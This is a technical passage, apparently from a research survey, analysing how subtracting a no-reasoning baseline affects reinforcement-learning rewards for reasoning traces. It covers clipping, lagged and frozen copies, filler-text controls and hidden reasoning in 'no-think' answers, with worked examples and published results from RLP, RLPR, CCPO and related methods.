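The trace's average contribution is p − q, so the second term is the square of that contribution. The term is 0.01 when reasoning adds 0.10 to accuracy and 0.49 when reasoning adds 0.70. A direct-answer baseline therefore removes the least noise on the questions where reasoning helps most.

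On hard questions, subtracting the reward of a single sampled direct answer can be worse than using no baseline. If the model is right 30% of the time with a trace and 20% without, the mean squared advantage is 0.30 with no baseline and 0.38 with one direct answer as the baseline. Averaging many direct answers lowers it to 0.22, and subtracting the mean reward instead gives 0.21. A single direct answer adds noise whenever accuracy with a trace is below 50%.

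So subtracting R0 can be expected to make learning less noisy on easy questions only in comparison with having no baseline, because GRPO's own baseline already reduces that noise. The case for R0 is stronger when training has no separate baseline for each question. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) mentions one such algorithm, REINFORCE++, which doesn't normalise rewards within each group. Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of responses to two questions. On the easy one, accuracy is 90% with a trace and 80% without, and on the hard one it is 30% and 10%. If training subtracts only the mean of the whole batch, the mean squared advantage is 0.24. If it first subtracts each question's average R0, the figure falls to 0.15, almost as low as with a separate mean for each question. R0 could also serve as a baseline when the model writes only one trace per question, since direct answers are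 short and take little compute.

Estimating one trace's contribution takes many samples. Han and colleagues fix the trace, sample K answers with it and K without it, and show that the difference between the two success rates has a variance of [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / K, where p and q are the true success rates with and without the trace. If p is 80%, q is 70% and K is 3, the standard deviation is about 0.35, more than three times the true contribution of 0.10. More samples didn't reliably help in practice. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B to plan computer programs, the average score on four coding benchmarks was 53.8% with K = 1, 54.9% with K = 3 and 53.2% with K = 5. They suggest that too much averaging hides useful differences between traces, but the scores are so close that chance could also explain the pattern.

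### When it does change what the model learns

The subtraction stops being a mere baseline under any of these conditions:

| Condition | Effect on learning |
|---|---|
| R0 depends on the sampled trace | Traces gain if they make the counterfactual answer worse |
| Training clips D, or uses a table of fixed rewards | Some differences between traces disappear, or some questions count for more |
| Training multiplies D by a score for the trace | The score counts for less when the trace adds little |
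| The gradient reaches the direct answer | Direct accuracy falls |
| The model chooses whether to reason | The choice can change if only responses with a trace lose R0 |
| D selects or weights the questions | Training concentrates on other questions |

R0 depends on the trace if, for example, the counterfactual answer comes from the first half of the trace rather than from no trace at all. Return to traces A and B, which lead to the right answer 90% and 65% of the time. Suppose that after only half of each trace the model is right 85% of the time with A and 30% with B. The contributions are then 0.05 and 0.35, and the average update is

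0.6 × 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.35 × (−0.6) = −0.072

The sign has changed, so training now favours B, even though A leads to more right answers.

*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that a baseline that depends on the action preserves the average update only if the algorithm adds back the gradient of the baseline's own average. In the example, this correction is 0.6 × 0.85 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.30 × (−0.6) = 0.132, which restores the original 0.060. A developer who uses a trace-dependent R0 therefore has to decide whether to include the correction, so that R0 can only affect noise, or leave it out and train the model toward a different goal, in this case writing traces whose second half matters.

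The achievable reduction in noise may be small. Tucker and colleagues separate the noise into parts that come from the starting situation, the choice of action and chance events after the action. An action-dependent baseline can reduce only the part from the choice of action. For traces A and B, if all gradients were equally large, 0.145 of the 0.16 would come from luck after the trace and only 0.015 from the choice of trace. On a simulated walking robot, Tucker and colleagues found that later chance events also caused most of the noise when they used plain returns. With a less noisy estimate of returns, an ideal action-dependent baseline would have helped, but the ones they managed to train did no better than ordinary baselines.

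Earlier papers had nevertheless reported large gains from such baselines, so Tucker and colleagues examined the code. One method, Q-Prop, rescaled the main part of the update but not the correction. Once they rescaled both, it did no better than the standard algorithm it was meant to improve. Another method fitted its baseline to the same batch of data that it then used for the update. Both implementations introduced a bias, and at least some of the gains came from that bias rather than from a reduction in noise. With counterfactual rewards, too, a method that subtracts R0 may beat one that doesn't because of an accompanying change in clipping, normalisation or filtering.

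The one exception to the rule about trace-dependent terms is that GRPO removes them when they are the same for every response in the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points this out for groups of two, where a symmetric bonus that depends on both responses has no effect on training.

Clipping turns R0, the score without a trace, into a threshold that a trace must exceed to earn any reward. RLPR scores a trace by the average probability that the model gives to the tokens of the reference answer, subtracts the same score without a trace, and clips the difference to the range from 0 to 1. If four traces give answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the probability without a trace is 0.6, the rewards are 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0.

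| Answer probability with the trace | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, before clipping | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Advantage without clipping | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| D, after clipping | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage with clipping | +0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The second trace raises the answer probability but gets no push, and the last two get the same push although one lowers the probability three times as much as the other. With clipping, the result also depends on R0, the answer probability without a trace. If R0 were 0.3 or lower, clipping would change nothing. If it were 0.9 or higher, every clipped value would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

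When Yu, Ji and colleagues trained on the raw answer probability instead, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 52.7% on TheoremQA, a set of science and mathematics problems, and from 56.5% to 54.1% on the Minerva mathematics benchmark. But this change removed both the subtraction and the clipping. If their training centres rewards within each group, as GRPO does, the subtraction alone can't explain the difference. Clipping might explain it, either directly or by changing which questions are used, because RLPR drops questions whose rewards vary little. In the example, clipping lowers the standard deviation of the rewards from 0.22 to 0.12. Clipping therefore makes RLPR more likely to drop questions that the model can already answer directly.

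Some clipping has no effect. TraceLift, for example, clips its difference to the range from −1 to 1, but Han and colleagues note that a difference between two success rates always falls within that range.

Clipping has a milder effect when rewards are right-or-wrong and the direct answer is sampled separately. If negative values of D become zero, a trace earns 1 only when its answer is right and the direct answer is wrong. When direct accuracy q is 70%, A earns 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27 on average and B earns 0.65 × 0.30 = 0.195. The better trace still earns more, but the gap is only 0.3 times as large as it is without clipping. Before rescaling by the standard deviation, clipping multiplies the average update on each question by 1 − q, so questions that the model often answers correctly without reasoning count for less.

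A developer can also set a fixed reward for each combination of right and wrong answers. As long as right answers earn more on average, this too changes the weight of the question but not the ranking of its traces. For example, doubling the penalty for a wrong answer with a trace when the direct answer is right multiplies the update by 1 + q. This gives more weight to questions the model can already answer directly, whereas clipping gives them less.

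CCPO also doesn't train on the plain difference, D. Li and colleagues standardise D with running averages, pass it through a function that compresses large values, and then normalise it within each group. Their theorem covers the raw difference, so it doesn't guarantee that the average update stays the same after these steps.

TraceLift adds half the second model's result to half the product of D and a quality score, which a separate model gives to the reasoning. Suppose the success rate without reasoning, R0, is 70%, and two traces with quality scores of 0.9 and 0.5 both raise it to 80%, so D is 0.10 for each. The better-written trace earns 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) × 0.10 = 0.02 more than the other. If the product used the success rate of 0.80 instead of D, the better-written trace would earn 0.16 more. Subtracting R0 therefore reduces the reward for polished reasoning that adds little. If D is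 negative, the more polished trace earns less than the other.

On the four coding benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.9% with the full TraceLift reward and 52.3% when Han and colleagues rewarded only the second model's success. Adding the quality score without multiplying it by D gave 51.6%. These results suggest that making the quality reward depend on usefulness helps, but they did not test multiplying the quality score by the plain success rate, so the effect of the subtraction alone is unknown.

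**Gradients through the direct answer.** If the training software differentiates all of E[R − R0], the update includes −∇E[R0], which pushes direct accuracy down. RLP avoids this by treating the reward as a constant. CCPO also gives the Solver some reward for answering correctly on its own, which works against a decline in direct accuracy.

If the model in the running example can choose whether to write a trace, ordinary outcome rewards already favour reasoning by 0.10. Subtracting the direct accuracy of 0.70 from every response's reward does not change this gap. If the developer subtracts it only from responses with a trace, those responses earn 0.10 on average while direct answers earn 0.70, so the model would learn to stop reasoning on a question where reasoning helps. Giving every direct answer a reward of zero restores the gap of 0.10 in favour of reasoning.

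The developer can then discourage unnecessary reasoning by penalizing the trace. With a penalty of 0.05, reasoning is still worthwhile on this question but not on one where it adds only 0.02. The same penalty would work with R, like the penalty for delay in Hanna and Corrado's model.

**Selecting questions.** A developer can also use the average D to decide which questions to train on. If a trace raises accuracy from 70% to 80% on one question and from 10% to 80% on another, weighting by contribution gives the second question seven times the weight of the first. This concentrates training where reasoning helps most, without changing which traces gain on either question. It requires a good estimate of the average D for each question. In the running example, a single pair of answers gives a D of zero or less 76% of the time, so a filter based on single pairs would usually discard the question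 even though reasoning helps on it.

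## Choosing the counterfactual answer

Subtracting the same R0 from every reward for a question leaves GRPO's updates unchanged. The choice of R0 still matters when the subtraction does change what the model learns, for example when there is clipping or when R0 depends on the sampled trace. It also matters whenever a developer reports D as a measure of how much reasoning helps.

| Source of R0 | What D measures | Extra cost | What can distort D | Does R0 depend on the sampled trace? |
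|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, current model | What the trace adds to the model's present ability | Fresh direct answers throughout training | Reasoning inside the direct answer; a fall in direct accuracy | No |
| Direct answer, lagged copy | The same, plus the model's recent change | A second set of weights and fresh direct answers | Recent gains or losses in direct accuracy | No |
| Direct answer, frozen copy | The same, plus all change since training began | One round of direct answers before training | All gains or losses in direct accuracy | No |
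| A separate solver's answer | What the trace adds to another model's own attempt | A run of the second model | Differences in skill between models | No, if sampled separately |
| Filler text in place of the trace | What the content adds beyond the extra tokens | Processing the filler, plus a short answer | Filler that breaks the answer format | Only if the filler matches the trace's length |
| The trace cut short | What the rest of the trace adds | A short answer for every trace | An answer the model had already worked out | Yes |
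| Another trace for the same question | Whether this trace beats the model's usual one | None in GRPO | Useful steps that both traces share | No |

### How well models answer directly

If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time without a trace, its traces can contribute at most 0.30 on average. The limit on D therefore depends on direct accuracy, which varies greatly with the task and with how much the model may write in its answer.

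In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode and in its no-think mode, which starts the reply with an empty thinking block.

| Benchmark | Thinking | No-think | Difference | Length of no-think response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 92.8% | 82.9% | 9.9 points | 958 tokens |
| GPQA (science) | 59.1% | 47.9% | 11.2 points | 1,365 tokens |
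| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 24.0% | 39.3 points | 4,062 tokens |

A response of 4,062 tokens is more than a bare answer. Using another language model as a judge, Wang and colleagues found reasoning in 92% to 100% of no-think responses from three Qwen3 models. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) likewise describes the no-think mode of released models as a softened form of thinking.

The amount of working in the direct answer can change D several-fold. Wang and colleagues trained one base model on a mixture of thinking and no-think examples. On MATH500 it scored 86.1% with thinking and 77.4% without, a difference of 9 points, but its no-think responses averaged 2,971 tokens. They also trained the same base model separately on each kind of example. The thinking version scored 86.7% and the no-think version scored 53.1%, a difference of 34 points, with no-think responses of 430 tokens. These two scores come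 from differently trained models, so the 34 points include more than the effect of the trace.

Other researchers don't let the model write any reasoning before it answers. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) start the model's reply with "Answer:" so that the model has to answer immediately. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) end the prompt the same way in *Reading Between the Dots*, and Greenblatt (2025) also forces immediate answers in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*.

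| Task | Model | Right when answering at once | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding five four-digit numbers | 11 open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters | 0–7% | Hanna and Corrado |
| Arithmetic with 5 to 7 nested operations | Qwen3.5-397B | near 0% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Multiplying two four-digit numbers | Qwen3.5-397B | 91% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Solving a chain of simple equations | DeepSeek V3 / Kimi K2 | 31% / 18% | Brauer and colleagues |
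| Adding two recalled facts, such as atomic numbers | DeepSeek V3 / Kimi K2 | 21% / 27% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Finding the last letter of a capital city's name, and similar puzzles | DeepSeek V3 / Kimi K2 | 61% / 69% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Fairly easy competition mathematics | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | Greenblatt |

For Qwen3.5-397B, a trace can therefore add at most 0.09 on multiplication but almost 1 on nested arithmetic, though both are calculation tasks. Model size doesn't reliably predict direct accuracy either. On sums of five numbers, Qwen2.5-14B was right 0.9% of the time and Qwen2.5-1.5B 7.2%. So a developer has to measure direct accuracy for the specific model and tasks, using a fixed answer format.

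### Thinking leakage

Training can also put reasoning into answers that are supposed to be direct. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with GRPO, always in no-think mode and with a reward that depended only on the final answer. They tested each model on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, with two responses per problem and room for 32,768 tokens in each. Accuracy rose at all three sizes. The 8B model went from 0.17 to 0.43, compared with 0.74 for the original model in thinking mode. The responses changed as well:

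| No-think responses, before and after training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 2.7k → 7.2k | 3.0k → 6.3k | 2.5k → 4.7k |
| Words such as "wait" or "hmm" per response | 1.3 → 13.0 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 1.2 → 3.3 |
| Think win rate | 50% → 94% | 50% → 86% | 50% → 84% |
| Activation shift | 0 → 0.56 | 0 → 0.40 | 0 → 0.21 |

To calculate the think win rate, Zhu and colleagues used the original model to score each response by how much more probable its text was after a thinking prompt than after a no-think prompt. The win rate is how often a response from the trained model scores higher than a no-think response from the original. The activation shift measures the network's internal state on a scale where 0 is the original model's no-think mode and 1 is its thinking mode.

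The trained models might have learned new methods that merely look like thinking. Zhu and colleagues tested this by intervening on the 8B model in several ways.

They first multiplied the change that training had made to the weights. With three times the change, accuracy in no-think mode reached 0.72, and no multiple exceeded the original model's 0.74 in thinking mode. About half of the responses now contained the tag that closes a thinking block, although the model had never opened one. The original model never wrote this tag in 1,260 no-think responses. Across all the enlarged changes, the tag typically came 91% of the way through the response, compared with 92% in ordinary thinking mode.

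The next test replaced part of the trained model's internal state with the original model's. At each layer, Zhu and colleagues identified eight directions that separate the original model's activations on the same text under the two prompts. While the trained model wrote its responses, the original model read the same tokens. The researchers replaced the trained model's activations along those directions with the original's and left everything else in the trained model unchanged.

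Out of 180 responses, the original model got 34 right and the trained model 74. With the eight directions replaced, the trained model got 44 right, so the replacement removed 30 of the 40 extra right answers, or 75% of the gain. Its responses also shrank from 7.0k to 4.2k tokens. Giving the original model the trained model's activations along the same directions raised its score from 34 to 54, half of the gain. Replacing the eight directions along which the activations vary most removed 9 of the extra right answers, or 22% of the gain, and replacing eight random directions removed none. With 180 responses per test, the percentages are imprecise, but the difference between 30 lost answers and 9 is unlikely to be due to chance.

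The no-think prompt differs from the thinking prompt only by the four tokens of its empty thinking block. When Zhu and colleagues stopped the 5% of attention heads that attend most to this block from attending to it, the original 8B model's activations moved 78% of the way to thinking mode. Doing the same to a random 5% of heads moved the activations 3% of the way. At every model size, the three heads that accounted for most of the effect of training were among the 5% that attend most to the block. Training therefore seems to have weakened the signal that keeps the model in no-think mode.

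GRPO itself creates some of the pressure to reason in the answer. When the original 8B model answered the same question several times, its right answers resembled thinking slightly more than its wrong ones, with win rates 1.6 to 5.9 points higher. One update computed from these answers raised the activation shift by 0.0075, while the same update with the advantages shuffled within each group lowered it by 0.0022. Reasoning makes a right answer more likely, so an outcome reward reinforces it wherever the model has room to write it.

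Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, found a similar effect in two Qwen3 models and MiniCPM4.1-8B, whether the models were trained with GRPO, supervised examples or self-distillation. Pushing the untrained models' activations along one direction towards thinking mode reproduced 92% to 110% of the best gain from training. Pushing nine improved models back along that direction removed 42% to 79% of their gains. Two other models had become worse in training and moved away from thinking mode. The same correction improved them, so it doesn't simply damage any model it is applied to. Liu and Honavar warn that the remaining gain may still include reasoning that this direction misses.

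Leakage makes D hard to interpret. Before training, Qwen3-8B's contribution was 0.74 − 0.17 = 0.57. If its accuracy in thinking mode stayed at 0.74, the contribution fell to 0.31 after training. Much of the reasoning has moved into the answer, so the trace appears to have lost almost half its value.

Zhu and colleagues rewarded the no-think answers. A developer who samples direct answers only to calculate R0 doesn't reinforce them, so this pressure is absent, although the two modes still share weights. The pressure returns when training rewards direct answers, as it does when a model learns to choose whether to reason. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined a model trained with a higher reward for correct answers without thinking than for correct answers with it. On AIME 2024, the model's "non-thinking" responses averaged 10,845 tokens, and its thinking responses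 averaged 11,976.

### Limiting the direct answer

A direct-answer mode with unlimited length therefore still allows reasoning, so the developer has to limit what the answer can contain. The simplest limit is a cap on length. Gan and colleagues argue that one cap for all questions works poorly, because the full reasoning for an easy question can be shorter than the plain solution to a hard one.

The method caps the length of non-thinking responses to each question. The cap is twice the average length of the solutions that follow the thinking block in the model's thinking responses to that question. If three solutions have 300, 400 and 500 tokens, the cap is 800. When there are no thinking responses, the cap is usually 1,000. A non-thinking response earns 2 if it is right, −1 if it is wrong and −2 if it exceeds the cap. With this rule, fewer than 10% of non-thinking responses contained hidden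 reasoning on each benchmark.

A cap can distort R0 in the other direction if it cuts off answers that would have been right. Suppose direct accuracy is 70% and the cap cuts off a fifth of the right answers. R0 falls to 56%, and D rises from 0.10 to 0.24 even though the traces are no better. The developer should therefore log the length of direct answers and the share that reach the cap, along with their accuracy.

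The stricter remedy is a fixed format that allows only the final number or letter. The model should use the same format for its answer after a trace, so that the trace is the only difference between the two conditions. Developers who can retrain the no-think mode could instead shorten its responses. Wang and colleagues cut them on MATH500 from 1,085 to 585 tokens without losing accuracy, mainly by using more no-think examples, taking them from different questions than the thinking examples, and teaching reasoning first.

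The token limit on the response with a trace also matters. Ma, He and colleagues (2025) compared thinking with an empty thinking block at equal numbers of tokens. With 700 tokens on AMC 23, a mathematics competition, the model scored 51.3% with the empty block and 28.9% with thinking. D would be −0.22, probably because 700 tokens are too few for the model to finish thinking. A higher limit could reverse the sign.

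### Current, lagged or frozen copies

Since training can change direct answers, it matters which version of the model writes them. Comparing the current model's traces with a frozen copy's direct answers gives

D (frozen) = D (current) + change in direct accuracy since the copy was made

Suppose the running example can develop in two ways:

| | At the start | Direct answers improve | Direct answers get worse |
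|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a trace | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| Direct accuracy, current model | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| D against the current model | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| D against the frozen copy | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

When the model's direct answers improve, comparing against the frozen copy makes the traces look more useful, although the model now depends on them less. When direct answers get worse but answers with a trace stay the same, only the comparison with the frozen copy correctly shows no gain. The current model is the right comparison for a developer who wants to know whether the model depends on its trace today. The frozen copy shows how much the model with its trace has improved on the original model's direct answers.

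RLP uses a lagged copy of the model. After every training step, each weight in the copy becomes 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the current model's. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that the model in training would drift too far from a frozen copy, while without a lag the difference would shrink towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies. The first point is right for long runs, as the left-hand case in the table shows. The second is less convincing, because the same weights can predict the next token much better after a useful thought than without one. The difference falls to zero only if the thoughts stop helping. The real danger of using the current model is that its direct answers may get worse, and a lag only postpones this because the copy's answers would eventually get worse too.

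How closely a lagged copy follows the model depends on the length of the run. If the copy keeps 99.9% of its own weights at each step, the starting weights make up half of it after 693 steps. In a run of 67 steps, the length of Zhu and colleagues' run with Qwen3-8B, they would make up 94%, so the copy would be practically frozen. After 10,000 steps they would be almost gone, and the copy would follow the model closely.

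A frozen copy also needs the least compute, because it can answer every training question once, in advance. Many GRPO set-ups, including Zhu and colleagues', already keep the original model in memory to penalise large departures from it. The current model is the better choice for a reward that needs the present value of R0, with the frozen copy's accuracy logged alongside. If the two values of R0 diverge, the model's ability to answer directly has changed, and a change in D may not come from the traces.

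### Filler text as a control for extra computation

A trace gives the model text to read back and more tokens to compute over before the answer. Filler text, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, supplies the extra tokens without the content. If a model does as well with filler as with its trace, it didn't need the content of the trace.

Early results suggested that this control would make little difference. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau et al., 2024) found that small models could learn to use filler on some tasks after special training, but that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it. Newer models often benefit from filler without special training. Greenblatt found that it raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics from 45% to 51%, and Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 points.

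How much filler helps depends heavily on the task. In Brauer and colleagues' tests, it raised DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61% on chained equations, but only from 21% to 24% on adding two recalled facts. Kimi K2.5, which has had reasoning training, went from 31% to 46% on the equations after an empty thinking block. Suppose a reasoning trace would bring DeepSeek V3 to 95% on the equations. Its contribution would be 0.64 against a direct answer and 0.34 against filler, so almost half of its apparent value would come from having more tokens.

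Some of that gain comes from real calculation. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, and copied the network's stored state at the filler tokens from one question to the other. With 100 dots as filler, the model then gave the answer to the question the state came from 13% of the time. But Baherwani and colleagues found a gain on multiplication even when they prevented the filler tokens from reading the question. Filler therefore controls for all the effects of extra tokens, including those unrelated to solving the problem.

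Matching the filler to the length of the trace causes two problems. Brauer and colleagues found that the gains from filler level off and then decline at very long lengths, and a trace can run to thousands of tokens. Matching lengths also makes R0 depend on the trace. If filler gives 40% accuracy at 300 tokens and 20% at 5,000, a model can raise D by 0.20 just by padding its trace. Setting one filler length per question in advance avoids this.

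The wrong filler can make R0 far too low. On multiplication, lists of animals or fruits cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy from 91% to almost zero, because the model abandoned the answer format and wrote at length. A trace with 95% accuracy would then appear to contribute 0.95, when it really adds 0.04 over a direct answer. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that filler improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions by up to 12.4 points, mostly in smaller models, but that using more than 64 copies of a special padding token severely lowered accuracy in all but one model.

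A filler's effect also depends on the examples in the prompt. With Qwen3-235B, the fillers that did the most harm without examples helped the most with ten. In Brauer and colleagues' tests, filler before the question didn't help. A developer should place the filler after the question, try several kinds on separate questions and keep the one with the highest accuracy, so that the trace's content is compared with the strongest baseline.

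### Separate solvers, cut traces and other traces

A separate solver allows a fair comparison only if it also answers with the trace. In CCPO it does, so its skill affects both R and R0. If a weak model's direct answers served as R0 for a strong model's traces, D would mostly measure the difference between the models. Li and colleagues also point out that some Solvers do better alone than with the Thinker, so the average contribution can be negative. The extra Solver runs also use compute, which Li and colleagues don't correct for in their comparisons with a shared reward.

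Comparing the full trace with a cut one measures only what the reasoning after the cut contributes. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time when it answers directly, 79% after half of its trace and 80% after all of it. Cutting at the halfway point gives a contribution of 0.01, although the whole trace contributes 0.10. Such cases are plausible, since Baherwani and colleagues cite evidence that researchers can read a model's final answer from its activations long before the trace reveals it. Rewarding this contribution can also favour a worse trace, as in the example of traces A and B.

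Comparing a trace with another trace for the same question, as GRPO does, makes D average zero no matter how much reasoning helps, and a decisive step gets no reward if every trace contains it.

### Matching the counterfactual to the purpose

Deciding when a model should reason requires comparing its reasoning traces with the answers users would otherwise get, which are the current model's direct answers in its normal format, with a cap for each question. The comparison should count tokens on both sides, since a direct answer of 4,000 tokens saves little. Pooling similar questions is usually better than measuring D, the difference in accuracy, on a single question. With accuracies of 80% and 70%, a standard error of 0.05 on one question requires about 150 responses of each kind.

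If the reward is meant to credit the content of the trace, R0 should come from the best filler, and only a bare answer should be allowed in both conditions. In GRPO, this R0 should be used for clipping or for selecting questions.

One can test whether answers rely on the trace by varying only the trace and keeping the weights, the question and the answer format the same. The variants are the trace cut at several points, plus an empty trace and a filler trace for comparison. The test scores should stay out of the reward, so that training can't teach the model to write traces that merely do well on the test.

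For any of these purposes, saving the starting model or its direct answers before training makes it possible to measure later changes in direct accuracy.

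## Four ways to reward a whole trace

Four published methods train on some version of D for a whole trace. Three of them, RLP, RLPR and CCPO, appeared earlier as examples of cancellation and clipping. The fourth comes from *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to check whether messages comply with safety policies.

| Method | Outcome with the trace | Counterfactual | What training does with the difference |
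|---|---|---|---|
| RLP | Log-probability of the next token in a document | The same from a lagged copy, with no thought | Subtracts the group mean |
| RLPR | Mean probability of the reference answer's tokens | The same with no trace | Clips it to the range 0 to 1 |
| CCPO | Whether a Solver is right after reading a Thinker's reasoning | Whether the Solver is right alone | Standardises and compresses it, then normalises within the group |
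| AdaGuard | Whether a safety verdict is right after reasoning | Whether a verdict without reasoning is right | Replaces it with a fixed score for each combination |

All four papers report gains over some baseline. None reports a run of its main method with only the subtraction removed, so the effect of R0 can only be inferred from the formulas and the nearest available comparison.

### Predicting the next token

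RLP trains on documents and needs no questions or answer checker. The training software picks one random position in each document, and the model writes 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each at that position. The reward for a thought is the log-probability that the model gives the true next token after the thought, minus the log-probability that the lagged copy gives the same token without a thought.

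Suppose the copy gives the true next token a probability of 0.20. If a thought raises this to 0.50, the reward is log(0.50 / 0.20) = 0.92, and if it lowers it to 0.10, the reward is −0.69. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that, averaged over the tokens that might come next, this reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. The update acts only on the probabilities of the thought's tokens, and RLP includes no ordinary next-token training.

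The main experiment applied RLP to Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 1 billion tokens of text and compared it with continued pretraining, which trains the model to predict the same text without thoughts. All the models then went through the same post-training, first on supervised examples and then with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers.

| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Original | Continued pretraining | RLP |
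|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 30.32% | 30.85% | 36.03% |
| Five mathematics benchmarks | 29.2% | 36.9% | 38.1% |
| Three science and knowledge benchmarks | 34.5% | 32.0% | 39.7% |
| Overall average after post-training | 39.34% | 39.90% | 42.51% |

The mathematics row is the mean of the five published scores. The paper instead divides their sum by six, apparently by mistake. Correcting this raises every overall average by about two points and changes the gaps between methods by at most half a point.

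In mathematics, continued pretraining did almost as well as RLP. RLP's lead comes mainly from the other benchmarks, partly because continued pretraining lowered scores there. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the score fell from 50.1% to 42.0% with continued pretraining and rose to 56.1% with RLP.

Writing 16 thoughts for each training position takes a lot of computation, so RLP uses more compute than continued pretraining on the same amount of text. The extra compute alone doesn't explain the gain. In a smaller experiment, Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared RLP on 170 million tokens with continued pretraining on 6 billion, which they estimate takes the same amount of computation. The model started at an average of 34.19% and reached 43.36% with RLP and 38.04% with continued pretraining. (This average is higher than the one in the table because it leaves out the hardest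 mathematics benchmark.)

The gain was much larger on Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2. Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP for 250 million tokens to a version that had trained on 19.8 trillion. It averaged 61.32%, against 42.81% for the version that had completed ordinary pretraining on 20 trillion. Its MMLU score was higher, at 78.8% against 54.1%, but its AMC23 score was lower, at 57.2% against 70.6%. After identical post-training, the RLP model scored 68.09% and the other 65.31%, so the lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. One likely reason is that RLP had taught the model to write out its working and finish with an answer, which post-training teaches anyway.

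Thought length mattered more than any other setting Hatamizadeh and colleagues varied. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the 1.7B model averaged 42.17%. With 512 tokens it averaged 24.65%, and with 64 tokens 11.50%, both well below the 34.03% it averaged before RLP. Rewarding thoughts for improving on the no-thought prediction therefore doesn't guarantee a better model.

These comparisons test only the simpler idea of rewarding a thought for the probability the model then gives to the next token. They don't test the subtraction, because the no-thought term cancels in the published algorithm. The closest rival in the paper, reinforcement pre-training (RPT), gives a thought a reward of 1 if the model then predicts the next token correctly and 0 if it doesn't. RLP did better than RPT with equal amounts of text (43.35% against 41.69%) and with equal compute (42.86% against 35.68%), which is evidence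 for graded rewards over all-or-nothing ones.

Because of the cancellation, RLP is closer to its forerunner, *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024), than the formulas suggest. *Quiet-STaR* had Mistral 7B write a short thought after every token of web text, many positions at a time. A small added network set how much to mix the predictions made with and without the thought, so that useless thoughts early in training did little harm. The reward for a thought was the log-probability of the next few true tokens minus the average for all thoughts at that position, which explicitly compares thoughts with each other, as RLP does in effect.

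Mistral's accuracy rose without any training on the test tasks, from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life). Longer thoughts gave larger gains.

Zelikman and colleagues also discarded all negative rewards because this made training more stable, though they note that it may introduce some bias. The choice of baseline would then matter when every thought makes the prediction worse than no thought would. Comparing with the average would still reinforce the less harmful thoughts, but comparing with the no-thought prediction would make every reward negative, so the model would learn nothing from that position.

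### Predicting a reference text

A single next token is weak evidence of whether a long piece of reasoning was good. Other methods score a trace by how well it helps a model predict a whole existing text. Gurung and Lapata (2025) did this for fiction, where there is no right answer to check, in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*. They collected 30 books published in or after 2024 and used 1,004 chapters from 22 of them for training. For each chapter, a Qwen2.5 model receives a sketch of the whole plot, a summary of the story so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan.

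A frozen copy of the starting model then scores the real next chapter with and without the plan. The measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The improvement is

I = 100 × (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it)

The reward is 0 if I is below 0.05%, 0.5 from 0.05% to 1%, 0.9 from 1% to 2%, and 1 above 2%. The thresholds are low because a plan gives little help in predicting a chapter's exact wording. Before training, the 7B model's plans made the prediction 0.06% worse on average.

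If training used I directly, the perplexity without the plan would have no effect. It is the same for every plan for a chapter, so I is just 100 minus a fixed multiple of the perplexity with the plan. GRPO removes the 100 when it subtracts the group mean and the multiple when it divides by the standard deviation. The thresholds change this. Suppose four plans give perplexities of 20.1, 19.9, 19.7 and 19.5:

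| Perplexity without a plan | Rewards for the four plans |
|---|---|
| 20.0 | 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1 |
| 19.6 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5 |

With the lower baseline, the model learns only that the last plan is best, whereas the higher one lets it learn to rank all four.

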